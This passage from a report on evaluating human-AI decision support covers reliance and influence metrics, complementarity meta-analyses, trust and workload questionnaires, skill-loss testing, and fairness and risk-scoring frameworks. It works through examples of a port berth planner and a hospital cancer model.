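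Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to the same contradiction in published experiments. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses two tasks. The operator has to judge how likely the AI is to be right about a case, then use that judgement to decide whether to follow it.

They define the reliance level as the probability that the operator chooses the AI's answer when the two disagree:

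*γ* = P(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ operator's first answer).

In the port example this equals the switch rate, which is 0.58 for the cautious planner and 0.82 for the deferential one. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who does not know the right answer in advance but sees the same information as the operator, draws the right conclusions from it and chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff.

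Suppose that the only useful clue to who is right is the AI's stated confidence, and that the 250 disagreements divide as follows.

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Planner right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Low | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI when the AI's confidence is high and the planner when it is low. This gives 120 + 70 = 190 right decisions among the disagreements and 890 overall. The appropriate reliance level is 150/250, or 0.60. The best policy that ignores the details of individual cases is always to follow the AI, which gives 850 right decisions overall. The port can therefore expect at most 40 more right decisions from combining the AI and the planner.

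Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal decision-maker could do while following the AI as often as the real operator does. The cautious planner switches for 145 ships. The ideal decision-maker would make all 145 switches where the AI's confidence is high, and could expect 887 right decisions. The planner therefore loses three right decisions by relying on the AI slightly too little (890 − 887) and 22 by switching in the wrong cases (887 − 865). The deferential planner switches for 205 ships. To switch that often, even the ideal decision-maker would have to follow 55 pieces of low-confidence advice, and could expect 868 right decisions. This planner loses 22 right decisions by relying on the AI too much (890 − 868) and three by switching in the wrong cases.

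Guo and colleagues call these amounts reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the possible gain, here 40 ships. The cautious planner has a reliance loss of 0.075 and a discrimination loss of 0.55, and the deferential planner has the reverse. The contradiction is resolved by the third planner's reliance level, which is 140/250, or 0.56. This planner relies on the AI slightly less often than the appropriate 0.60, but most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong cases in which to rely on it.

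Each kind of loss needs a different remedy. The deferential planner should switch less often, and Guo and colleagues suggest that figures on the AI's past accuracy may help people whose general expectations of it are wrong. The cautious planner already switches about as often as needed but for the wrong ships, and might benefit from better explanations or from prompts to think before accepting advice. Operators may also have different priorities from the researchers. A planner who thinks an idle berth is much worse than a waiting ship will sensibly depart from a benchmark that counts both errors equally.

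Guo and colleagues applied the method to three well-known experiments and identified losses that the original analyses had not accounted for. The method is harder to use in real workplaces, because the researcher has to know what information the operator had and how well it predicted whether the operator or the AI would be right. A scan gives a radiologist far more information than a confidence label does, so the benchmark depends on how much of that information the researcher includes.

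### Measuring the AI's influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, argue that a good measure should show how far the AI changed people's decisions and whether it changed them for the better. They replace RSR and RAIR with two odds ratios. Automation bias is

odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice ÷ odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice,

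where the odds are the number of such cases divided by the number of all other cases. Self-anchoring bias compares the odds of rejecting right advice with the odds of switching to it. In both, a value well above 1 is a sign of bias. The automation bias ratio is 0.65 for the cautious planner at the port and 2.43 for the deferential one, although their accuracy is the same.

The influence index measures how much closer people move to the AI:

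influence index = agreement between final decision and advice − agreement between first decision and advice,

after adjusting both terms for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If chance agreement at the port is 50%, the index is 0.29 for the cautious planner and 0.41 for the deferential one. The index therefore rewards following the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

Campagner and colleagues also define an appropriate reliance score, which counts the cases in which people switch to right advice, reject wrong advice, gain confidence because the AI agrees with a right answer, or lose confidence when it agrees with a wrong one. Appropriate influence compares this score with the score expected by chance, so that 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than chance.

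Four sequential tests with medical staff and simulated AI systems used these measures. Twelve radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 MRI scans, 21 medical professionals classified 20 electrocardiograms, and seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays. In the largest study, 274 specialists and trainees assessed up to 90 short endoscopy videos. The AI's accuracy was between 70% and 80%. The paper reports 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, although the four groups add up to 314 people.

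| Measure | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The MRI results show that the agreement rate can be misleading. The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time, but they switched to its answer in only 3% of cases. They hardly ever gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and they rejected right advice far more often than they accepted it. Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make radiologists more aware of what the AI can do. This might help, but the radiologists were already right 79% of the time and the AI only 80%. If the campaign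 made them follow all advice more readily, they could lose as many right answers as they gained.

The exception was a group of less confident radiologists who saw the AI's answer without an explanation. Their appropriate reliance was 0.50 and their appropriate influence slightly positive. In the ECG study, novices who saw only the AI's answer changed their minds in about a quarter of cases, always towards the AI, while most other groups did so in fewer than a tenth. Averages across a whole profession can hide such differences.

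Several of these numbers should be read with caution. The X-ray study covers 84 decisions. The overall influence index of 0.00 for MRI is hard to reconcile with the values between 0.03 and 0.18 that the same paper gives for every subgroup. Campagner and colleagues also infer that the X-ray and ECG groups benefited most from the AI because their influence indices were highest, but the index does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A better sign of benefit is their estimate of how many decisions it takes for the AI to prevent one error, which was five for ECGs, six for X-rays, 12 for endoscopy and 19 for MRI.

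People may also change their minds for reasons other than the advice. In the endoscopy study, clinicians watched each video a second time with the AI's markings, so a second look alone may have corrected some errors. In the MRI study, about half of all changes moved away from the AI's answer. The port example assumes that planners never abandon an answer that matches the AI's, which is too simple for real clinicians.

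Another weakness of the appropriate reliance score is that confident experts can score badly while making excellent decisions. When a clinician is right and the AI agrees, the case counts only if the clinician's confidence rises, which is impossible if they already chose the top of the scale.

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled results from largely the same clinicians. When the AI contradicted them, the clinicians switched to its answer 28% of the time, ranging from 13% for MRI to 44% for X-rays. They rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In the pooled results, accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points, although the abstract gives two. Accuracy rose even in the X-ray study, where the AI was less accurate than the average clinician, so an AI need not be better than its users to help them.

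Cabitza and colleagues report an appropriate reliance of 0.28, while Campagner and colleagues report 0.51 using the same formula. For ECGs, the scores are 0.17 and 0.52 respectively. Different handling of confidence may explain the gap. Cabitza and colleagues propose that a score below 0.20 should prompt corrective measures, which the ECG system would need if its score is 0.17 but not if it is 0.52. Until researchers agree on how to calculate the score, a hospital would do better to publish the counts of all eight patterns, from which anyone can calculate RAIR, RSR and both bias ratios.

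### How often the pair does better than either alone

Helping clinicians improve is an easier goal than complementarity, because clinicians can improve with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126, and yielded 370 effect sizes. These are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

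The human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) for decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options. Tasks in which people create something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 effect sizes it could have been due to chance.

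The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, which would mean that operators add least on the tasks where they most need the AI.

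These averages predict little about any particular port or hospital. Nearly all the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and the experimental tasks may not resemble those at work. The method also makes complementarity slightly harder to show, because its baseline is the higher of two measured scores, which chance tends to inflate.

The same researchers have since built a synthesis that AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern is much the same, with combinations of people and AI doing better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task,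 but the researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments because those studies may also differ in other ways.

The new synthesis has its own weaknesses. AI agents searched for papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The synthesis also excludes experiments with simple predictive models, so it provides no direct evidence about systems like the port's arrival model. Still, two largely separate sets of studies, covering different kinds of AI, show effects in the same direction.

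Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include a comparison with the AI alone. Most of the literature therefore shows whether people perform better with AI than without it, but not whether people using AI perform better than the AI alone. Where law or ethics requires a clinician to decide, comparing clinicians with and without AI may be enough. A port that could legally let the software assign some berths by itself also needs to compare operators using the software with the software alone.

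### When the right answer is missing or misleading

All these measures require knowing the right answer, and for some decisions it never becomes known. The planner finds out within hours, when the ship arrives. But a clinician who overrides a cancer warning may never order the biopsy that would show whether the warning was correct, and journalists can disagree for years about whether an article is misleading. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that even when the answer does become known, it comes too late to help the person making the decision, who wouldn't need the AI's prediction if the answer were available in time.

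The usual solution is to test operators on past cases with an established answer, as Campagner and colleagues did. Errors in those answers distort the results, though often only modestly. Suppose the port's records are wrong about one in ten of the 250 disagreements. The cautious planner's measured RAIR would fall from 0.70 to about 0.68 and the RSR from 0.60 to about 0.56, making the planner seem slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. The distortion could be larger if the errors were not random, for example if the experts who supplied the answers had seen the AI's advice first.

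Ferrario and colleagues see complementarity as a track record, and accept that a clinician cannot use it to decide how to treat an individual patient. If an arrangement of people and AI has repeatedly done better than either alone on the same task, a patient or regulator has some reason to accept its next decision. The record loses value when the model, the staff or the cases change, so Ferrario and colleagues treat it as one piece of evidence, alongside others such as the pair's stability under updates and the competence of its users.

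Another objection is that these measures count good decisions that turn out badly as failures. In the port example, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI whenever its confidence is high, but the AI is wrong in 30 of those 150 disagreements, and all 30 count as failures under RSR. Following the planner when the AI's confidence is low produces another 30 failures under RAIR. The ideal decision-maker therefore has an RAIR of 0.80 and an RSR of 0.70, so a port could not meet a target of 1 for both with the available information.

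Guo and colleagues' method compares operators with the best achievable result across many cases. It also distinguishes close calls from obvious mistakes. Following the AI when it has a 51% chance of being right and the planner has a 49% chance is a close call, whereas following it when it has a 20% chance is a serious error, even if both decisions turn out wrong. A manager reviewing one bad outcome should therefore ask what the planner could have known at the time. RAIR and RSR measure habits, so they are a poor basis for blaming someone for a single decision.

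Complementarity can also be achieved with either a tiny improvement or a large one. The cautious planner makes 15 more right decisions than the AI in 1,000 cases. If reviewing each ship takes five minutes, the reviews take about 83 hours in total, or five and a half hours for each additional right decision. This may be worthwhile if a wrong berth costs tens of thousands of euros, but wasteful if it costs a few hundred. Ferrario and colleagues recommend reporting the resources used, such as review time, together with the size of the gain. They also warn that performance can improve overall while getting worse for one group. A journalist and an AI might do better together on English articles and worse on Greek ones, so a newsroom that sets separate accuracy targets for each language should also calculate complementarity for each.

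## Measuring trust, understanding, workload and skill

Two planners with identical decision records may need different help. One follows the arrival model because they trust it, and may need to see more of its errors. The other doubts the model but follows it because they have only two minutes per ship, and may need more time. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) would not distinguish them, so a team also has to find out what operators think of the AI, whether they know its weaknesses, how hard they are working and what they could do without it. Researchers often skip some of this. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, only five measured mental demand and four measured understanding, mostly by asking people to rate themselves.

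### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire for measuring trust in AI is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. People rate statements such as "I can trust the system" and "The system looks deceptive" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so some researchers reverse the distrust ratings, turning a 6 into a 2, and average all 12. Others report separate trust and distrust scores.

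Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested both approaches with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one of the two AIs working well and the other failing. The failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Two separate scores fitted the answers better than one. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more counts as good, the two-score model reached 0.952 and the single-score model 0.887. On another index, where good models fall below 0.06, the two-score model was still too high at 0.103.

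A single score can also hide useful differences between users. If a port's day planner averages 5 on the trust statements and 4 on the distrust statements, and the night planner averages 4 and 2.6, both get a combined score of about 4.6. But the day planner is both willing to depend on the model and suspicious of it, so someone should ask what made them suspicious.

Participants in this study watched an AI but made no decisions with it, and its failures were hard to miss. The results support the scale as a measure of attitude, but they do not show that it predicts whether someone will take the AI's advice. The scale also has no correct score, since a 5.5 may be reasonable for a good model and too high for a bad one. To check whether trust is justified, a team could have operators work with two versions of known accuracy and see whether they rate the weaker one lower.

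Newer questionnaires measure aspects of trust separately or measure trust in a specific situation. A 15-item scale by Chancey and colleagues (2017) covers a system's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). The eight-item Situational Trust Scale measures trust in a particular setting. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between situational trust and the Jian trust score, so the two largely overlap.

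TrustSense comes from the FAITH project, which continues some of THEMIS 5.0's work. It began as a questionnaire about individual traits. *Charting Trustworthiness* (Fotis, Kioskli and Seralidou, 2025) describes how it became a measure of a whole team's maturity in handling AI after 35 project partners reviewed it in a workshop. Its 24 statements cover topics such as whether the team routinely identifies threats and knows what its AI systems are for. Team members answer from 1 to 5, and the organisation weights the topics by importance. The scores reflect how an organisation sees its own practices, so they cannot replace a measure of an operator's trust. Fotis and colleagues had not yet tested the questionnaire's reliability.

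### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

Developers cannot tell from a low trust score what to change, but the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is more specific. A US public-private programme derived it from the standards that American intelligence agencies apply to their analysts' reports. Users rate a system from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on nine criteria: sources, uncertainty, the separation of results from underlying data, alternatives, relevance to the user, logic, change from earlier analyses, accuracy and visual presentation. The question on logic is "How well can the system help the user understand how it derived its results?" The ratings add up to between 9 and 36.

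*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) tested MAST with two tools, each in a full version designed to score well and a basic version designed to score poorly. In one experiment, 146 airport security officers judged whether 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The full version also showed the AI's confidence, warnings and details of its training data. In the other, 23 intelligence analysts used READIT, a text-analysis tool, to investigate a fictional terrorist threat. Four researchers compared the analysts' 250-word reports with the true explanation.

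| Average result | Officers, full version | Officers, basic version | Analysts, full version | Analysts, basic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Jian trust score (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% right | 75% right | Report score 2.82 | Report score 3.33 |

The full versions got significantly higher MAST totals in both experiments, but significantly higher trust on the Jian scale only among the officers. Performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, though the one with 23 analysts could easily have missed a real difference. The face-matching algorithm was right for about 60% of the 40 difficult pairs and over 95% of the 40 easy ones. On its own, it would therefore have been right about 78% of the time, roughly as often as the officers who used it.

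Officers with the full version also rated the system's accuracy higher, at 2.82 against 2.42 out of 4, although both versions ran the same algorithm. They were apparently responding to the information about accuracy on the screen. The questionnaire may have added to this effect, because each MAST question came with a description of the relevant feature. MAST is therefore useful as a checklist of missing information, and a poor rating for "alternatives" shows a designer what to improve. But a high total is weak evidence that the system is accurate or that people make good decisions with it. Salehi and colleagues caution that higher ratings may not lead to better joint performance.

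### Using MAST to redesign a tool

*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turns the scorecard into a design procedure. A team chooses a use for the AI, decides what the tool should do and sets a target rating for each MAST criterion. It then designs features to reach those targets and shows mock-ups to people outside the team. If the mock-ups do well enough, the team builds working prototypes and tests them on realistic tasks, returning to an earlier step if they fall short.

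The researchers developed READIT this way. The first design, READIT 1.0, searched social media for security threats and summarised influential posts by extracting passages from them. Its full version also flagged possible disinformation and suggested an alternative summary when the data looked unreliable. In an online study, 43 people watched a demonstration of either the full version or a reduced one. Those who saw the full version trusted it more and rated it higher on eight of the nine criteria.

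READIT 1.0 had met its MAST targets, but the team abandoned it. They had no suitable dataset for the planned analyses, and pilot participants and other advisers doubted that it would make a credible prototype for real analysts. READIT 2.0 instead searched thousands of fictional news reports and wrote summaries in its own words. Both versions of READIT 2.0 had a timeline and a grid showing how similar the topics were. The full version also had a chart of topic clusters, links from summaries to the original documents, and pages about the data and models.

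MAST helped the team choose these features, but practical checks and conversations revealed the main faults of the first design. The 23 analysts used the second design. Cohen and colleagues concluded that it had met its goals, although the full version had not led to better reports. Their procedure encourages teams to measure decisions as well as ratings. A port or hospital that adopts this procedure should release a system only if it improves decisions.

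### Whether stated trust matches behaviour

People who say they trust an AI tend to follow its advice more, but the link is loose. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI's advice, so trust accounts for about 18% of the variation in agreement. However, within each group that saw the same kind of explanation, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This can happen if the groups with higher average trust also agreed more with the AI, but it means the overall correlation is a poor guide to how any one journalist will respond to the advice.

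In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students criticised AI for inventing facts and being weak at mathematics, yet relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to approaching them. The evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it helps explain how reliance can differ from trust but does not measure how often this happens.

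The timing of the question matters too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people's general tendency to trust, a personality trait, has not predicted their reliance on AI in earlier studies. Its experiment therefore collects a trust rating after each problem, to test whether it predicts a switch to the AI's answer the next time the person and the AI disagree. A port could do the same during a test session, although repeated questions may make planners more wary.

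After an AI makes mistakes, people's trust in it and their reliance on it can change by different amounts. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies. In one of them, by Klingbeil and colleagues, reliance fell less than reported trust after the AI made errors. Most of the other studies did not measure behaviour after errors. Still, this one result is reason enough for a hospital not to assume that clinicians who have lost trust in a model have also stopped following it.

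Operators may not notice bad advice unless they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model. The model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

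Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. The first experiment used 123 students and deliberately tricky questions, so its percentages will not carry over to a port. The pattern might still carry over, because a good record did not increase reliance on a conversational assistant significantly more than on one-line hints, which are closer to what an arrival model provides. If operators seldom learn the outcome, as in many hospitals, the team would have to provide feedback from past cases.

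### Understanding: predicting when the AI will fail

Asking operators whether they understand the AI mostly measures their confidence. A better test is to show them past cases without the AI's output and ask them to predict its mistakes. For example, a planner might see a ship's route, a gap in its transponder signal and the weather, and predict whether the model put the ship in the right berth slot.

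The share of a planner's predictions that are correct is a misleading score because model failures are uncommon. Suppose the model is wrong for 10 of 50 ships. A planner who expects 12 failures and is right about six of them makes 40 correct predictions, or 80%. Someone who knows nothing about the model and always predicts that it will be right also scores 80%. The team should therefore report both the share of failures caught and the share of the model's good predictions wrongly doubted. These rates are 60% and 15% for the first planner, and both are zero for the second.

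Planners can also state a probability that the model is right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between this probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Always answering 80% gives

0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16.

Lower scores are better, so a planner who gets below 0.16 knows something about which ships cause trouble, beyond the model's average accuracy.

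A planner may do well on the test simply by expecting the model to fail whenever a case looks difficult. The test should therefore include ships that are hard for people but easy for the model, and the reverse. A planner who does well may still not use this knowledge at the end of a long shift.

Asking users about what is on the screen can reveal simpler misunderstandings. Salehi and colleagues suspect that some analysts thought large bubbles in READIT's topic chart marked important topics, when they marked normal ones and the task was to find unusual ones. The training video had covered this point. Asking the analysts afterwards what a large bubble meant would have shown whether they had misread the chart, which their trust ratings could not show.

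### Workload: ratings and decision time

The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100, answering questions such as "How mentally demanding was the task?" On the performance scale, 0 means perfect and 100 means failure, so a high number is bad on every scale.

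In the full version, people also compare the six scales in 15 pairs and choose which scale in each pair contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it.

| Scale | Planner's rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 |

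The weighted average is 990/15, or 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average, which here is 50. A port that switches methods between two tests could mistake the difference for a change in workload.

The NASA-TLX depends on what people remember and are willing to admit. Decision time comes from the system's logs, but its meaning is often unclear. Officers with the full face-matching tool took 13.3 seconds per decision, against 11.3 with the basic one. They may have been checking more carefully or just reading more text. Separating the times for right and wrong advice makes them easier to interpret. If planners used to spend longer on wrong advice and now spend the same time on both, they may have stopped noticing warning signs.

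Researchers also have to say exactly what they timed. Cohen and colleagues report that analysts with the full version of READIT took ten minutes longer on average. But for the same groups, Salehi and colleagues list average response times of 274 and 214 seconds, which were not significantly different.

### Skill without the AI

Operators who always have advice get less practice at deciding alone. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found fewer growths after it had come into routine use than before. To detect such a loss of skill, a team can regularly test operators without the AI. For example, every three months a planner could assign berth slots to 20 past arrivals with the model switched off. The team would then compare the share of correct slots with the planner's results from before the port introduced the model.

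Twenty ships are too few to judge one planner. If a planner's true rate is 80%, chance will typically move the score by about nine percentage points either way. For 12 planners with 20 different ships each, the typical error in the group's average is under three points. The test can therefore detect a loss of skill in the group long before it can identify which planners need training. Each round needs new ships of similar difficulty, including some in storms, so that scores don't change because planners remember earlier ships or because the weather differs.

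First answers in a sequential test are an easy substitute for a separate test of unaided skill, but people who know that advice is coming may not try as hard. Reliance measures can miss a loss of skill. If a planner was right and the AI wrong about 100 ships in 1,000, and the planner kept 60 of those answers, RSR was 0.60. If fading skill reduces the 100 ships to 60 and the planner keeps 36 of those answers, RSR is still 0.60, but there are 24 fewer correct decisions.

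### When trust rises and decisions get worse

Suppose a port introduces a new screen that explains every prediction but keeps the same model. A planner tries the old and new screens on comparable sets of 200 past arrivals. In each set, the planner's first answer and the model are both right for 130 ships, only the model is right for 30, only the planner for 30, and neither for 10.

| Measure | Old screen | New screen |
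|---|---|---|
| Jian trust score (1–7) | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| NASA-TLX (0–100) | 58 | 45 |
| Time per ship | 90 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Model failures predicted in a separate test | 60% | 40% |
| Switches to the model when only it was right | 20 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Right first answers kept when only the planner was right | 22 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Right decisions | 172 of 200 | 168 of 200 |

With the new screen, the planner trusts the model more, finds the work easier and finishes sooner, but makes four more mistakes. The planner gains six right decisions by accepting more good advice and loses ten by accepting more bad advice. A manager who saw only the first three rows would miss this. The planner also predicts fewer of the model's failures, which suggests that the explanations made wrong predictions look plausible, so practice with the model's past errors might help more than further explanation.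 The port can weigh the 100 minutes of the planner's time saved against the four extra mistakes.

The table below matches the questions an evaluator might ask to these measures.

| Question | Measure | When to take it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are operators willing to depend on the AI? | Jian scale, with separate trust and distrust scores | After a test session, and again after a change to the model | Attitude may not match behaviour |
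| What information do users find lacking? | MAST | With mock-ups and prototypes | Extra features can raise ratings without improving decisions |
| Do operators know when the AI will fail? | Predicting its errors on past cases | Before release and after each update | Operators may not use the knowledge under pressure |
| How demanding is the work? | NASA-TLX | Straight after a task or shift | A low score may mean that operators have stopped checking |
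| Do operators take longer over bad advice? | Decision time, split by right and wrong advice | Continuously, from system logs | Slow decisions may reflect confusion |
| Could operators manage without the AI? | Cases with the AI switched off | Before introduction, then every few months | Small samples hide individual losses |

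## Scoring the system and choosing among improvements

A team that knows how operators use an AI can see where decisions go wrong, but it still has to choose what to change. In the Trustworthiness Optimisation Process (TOP), the Assess stage scores the system and estimates its risks, the Explore stage tests possible improvements and ranks them, and the Enhance stage deploys the chosen one. Fikardos and colleagues let the team choose the metrics, risk tool and ranking method, so two teams could follow the procedure correctly and make different changes to the same system.

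### Scores for accuracy, fairness and robustness

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. A team calculates it overall and for each group. Fairness scores compare groups in other ways, and a model can do well on one of them and badly on another.

The hospital described earlier had 100 cancers among 1,000 older patients and 50 among 1,000 younger ones. Its model found 90 of the cancers in the older group and 35 in the younger group. Suppose it also raised 30 false alarms in the older group and 25 in the younger group.

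| | Older patients | Younger patients | Younger minus older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 960/1,000 = 96% | 960/1,000 = 96% | 0 |
| Share flagged | 120/1,000 = 12% | 60/1,000 = 6% | −0.06 |
| Share of cancers found | 90/100 = 90% | 35/50 = 70% | −0.20 |

The gap in the second row is the statistical parity difference, and the gap in the third is the equal opportunity difference. If *ŷ* = 1 means that the model predicts the favourable outcome (here, a flag that leads to further tests) and *y* = 1 means that the person really belongs in that class, then

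statistical parity difference = P(*ŷ* = 1 | disadvantaged group) − P(*ŷ* = 1 | advantaged group),

equal opportunity difference = P(*ŷ* = 1 | *y* = 1, disadvantaged group) − P(*ŷ* = 1 | *y* = 1, advantaged group).

Both are 0 when the groups fare equally. In their case study, Fikardos and colleagues accept scores between −0.1 and 0.1, so this model would pass on statistical parity and fail on equal opportunity. They also use disparate impact, which divides the two shares flagged instead of subtracting them, and accept values from 0.7 to 1.3. Here it is 0.06/0.12 = 0.5, which clearly fails. The same two shares pass on statistical parity because, when the favourable outcome is rare, the difference between groups can be small even if one group's share is twice the other's.

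The limits themselves have little justification. In *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy*, Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues remark that such thresholds are often arbitrary and cite an analysis of loan decisions that used 0.06. A gap of 0.08 would exceed that limit but not the one in TOP's case study. Small groups also make it harder to tell whether a gap exceeds the limit. With only 50 cancers among the younger patients, the 95% confidence interval for the hospital's 20-point gap in detection runs from about 6 to 34 points, so the hospital cannot be sure that the true gap exceeds a limit of 10 points.

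Robustness scores compare the model's results before and after a change to its inputs. A port could take 1,000 past arrivals, delete three hours of transponder signals from each and run the arrival model again. If the model put 850 ships in the right berth slot with the full data and 780 with the gaps, its accuracy fell by seven percentage points. The port could also count how many predictions stayed the same. It would need to consider accuracy alongside that count, because a model that put every ship in the same slot would never change its predictions but would be useless for planning.

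The simulated changes should resemble those that occur in use. Transponders fail in storms, so deleting signals from calm-weather voyages may understate the problem. A newsroom also faces people who reword false claims to get them past the model, so its test should include deliberate attacks as well as accidental errors.

### From scores to risks

A score measures how often a model fails, but not how much harm the failures do. If the arrival model is wrong for 5% of ferries and 5% of tankers, the ferry errors may cost the port a very different amount from the tanker errors. The risk assessment in TOP's Assess stage therefore combines the likelihood of each problem with the harm it would cause, and suggests controls (measures to reduce the risk).

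IT Innovation, the Southampton centre, developed Spyderisk, a tool for such assessments. The analyst draws a diagram of the system's assets (such as a data feed, a model, a server and a planner) and the links between them. The software compares the diagram with a knowledge base of threats and lists those that apply. The analyst rates how serious each consequence would be. Spyderisk then estimates how likely each consequence is, combines seriousness and likelihood into a risk level, and proposes controls.

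Because the diagram includes the links, the software can follow a chain of causes. In the port, a storm interrupts the transponder feed, the model fills the gap with an old position, the predicted arrival is five hours early and the berth stands empty. A control anywhere along the chain would reduce the final risk. The port could buy a second source of position data, or have the screen warn the planner when a position is old. The results depend on the diagram and the knowledge base, so a threat missing from both will not appear. The team also has to decide how to convert a measured score into a likelihood, for example whether a seven-point loss of accuracy makes a wrong berth plan "likely" or only "possible".

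AI_TAF, a framework from the FAITH project, uses simpler arithmetic. Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues (2025), in *AI_TAF*, divide the work into six phases. The assessor describes the system, rates the threats, rates their impact, rates the system's vulnerability, calculates the risks and selects controls. Each rating runs from 1 to 5, and

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact.

| Rating | Threat: how often it occurs | Vulnerability: share of available controls in place | Impact on trustworthiness |
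|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 10 years | More than 80% | Negligible |
| 2 | Once in 5 years | 60–80% | Minimal |
| 3 | Once in 2 years | 40–60% | Moderate |
| 4 | Once a year | 20–40% | Substantial |
| 5 | Twice a year | None | Severe |

A product of up to 24 means low risk, 25 to 50 medium, 51 to 75 high and 76 to 125 very high. Seralidou and colleagues warn that these numbers only rank risks, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% probability. They also recommend reporting the three ratings separately, because different risks can have the same product. A frequent nuisance (5 × 4 × 1) and a rare disaster (1 × 4 × 5) both score 20, so a hospital that looked only at the product could dismiss the disaster as low risk.

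The framework then adjusts the risk level for the responsible team's maturity in handling AI, lowering it by one step if that maturity is at least "medium" and raising it by one step otherwise. Lowering the level for a "medium" team is generous, since the framework describes such a team as having "significant gaps". An optional second step raises the level if the likely attackers are more sophisticated than the team and lowers it if they are less so.

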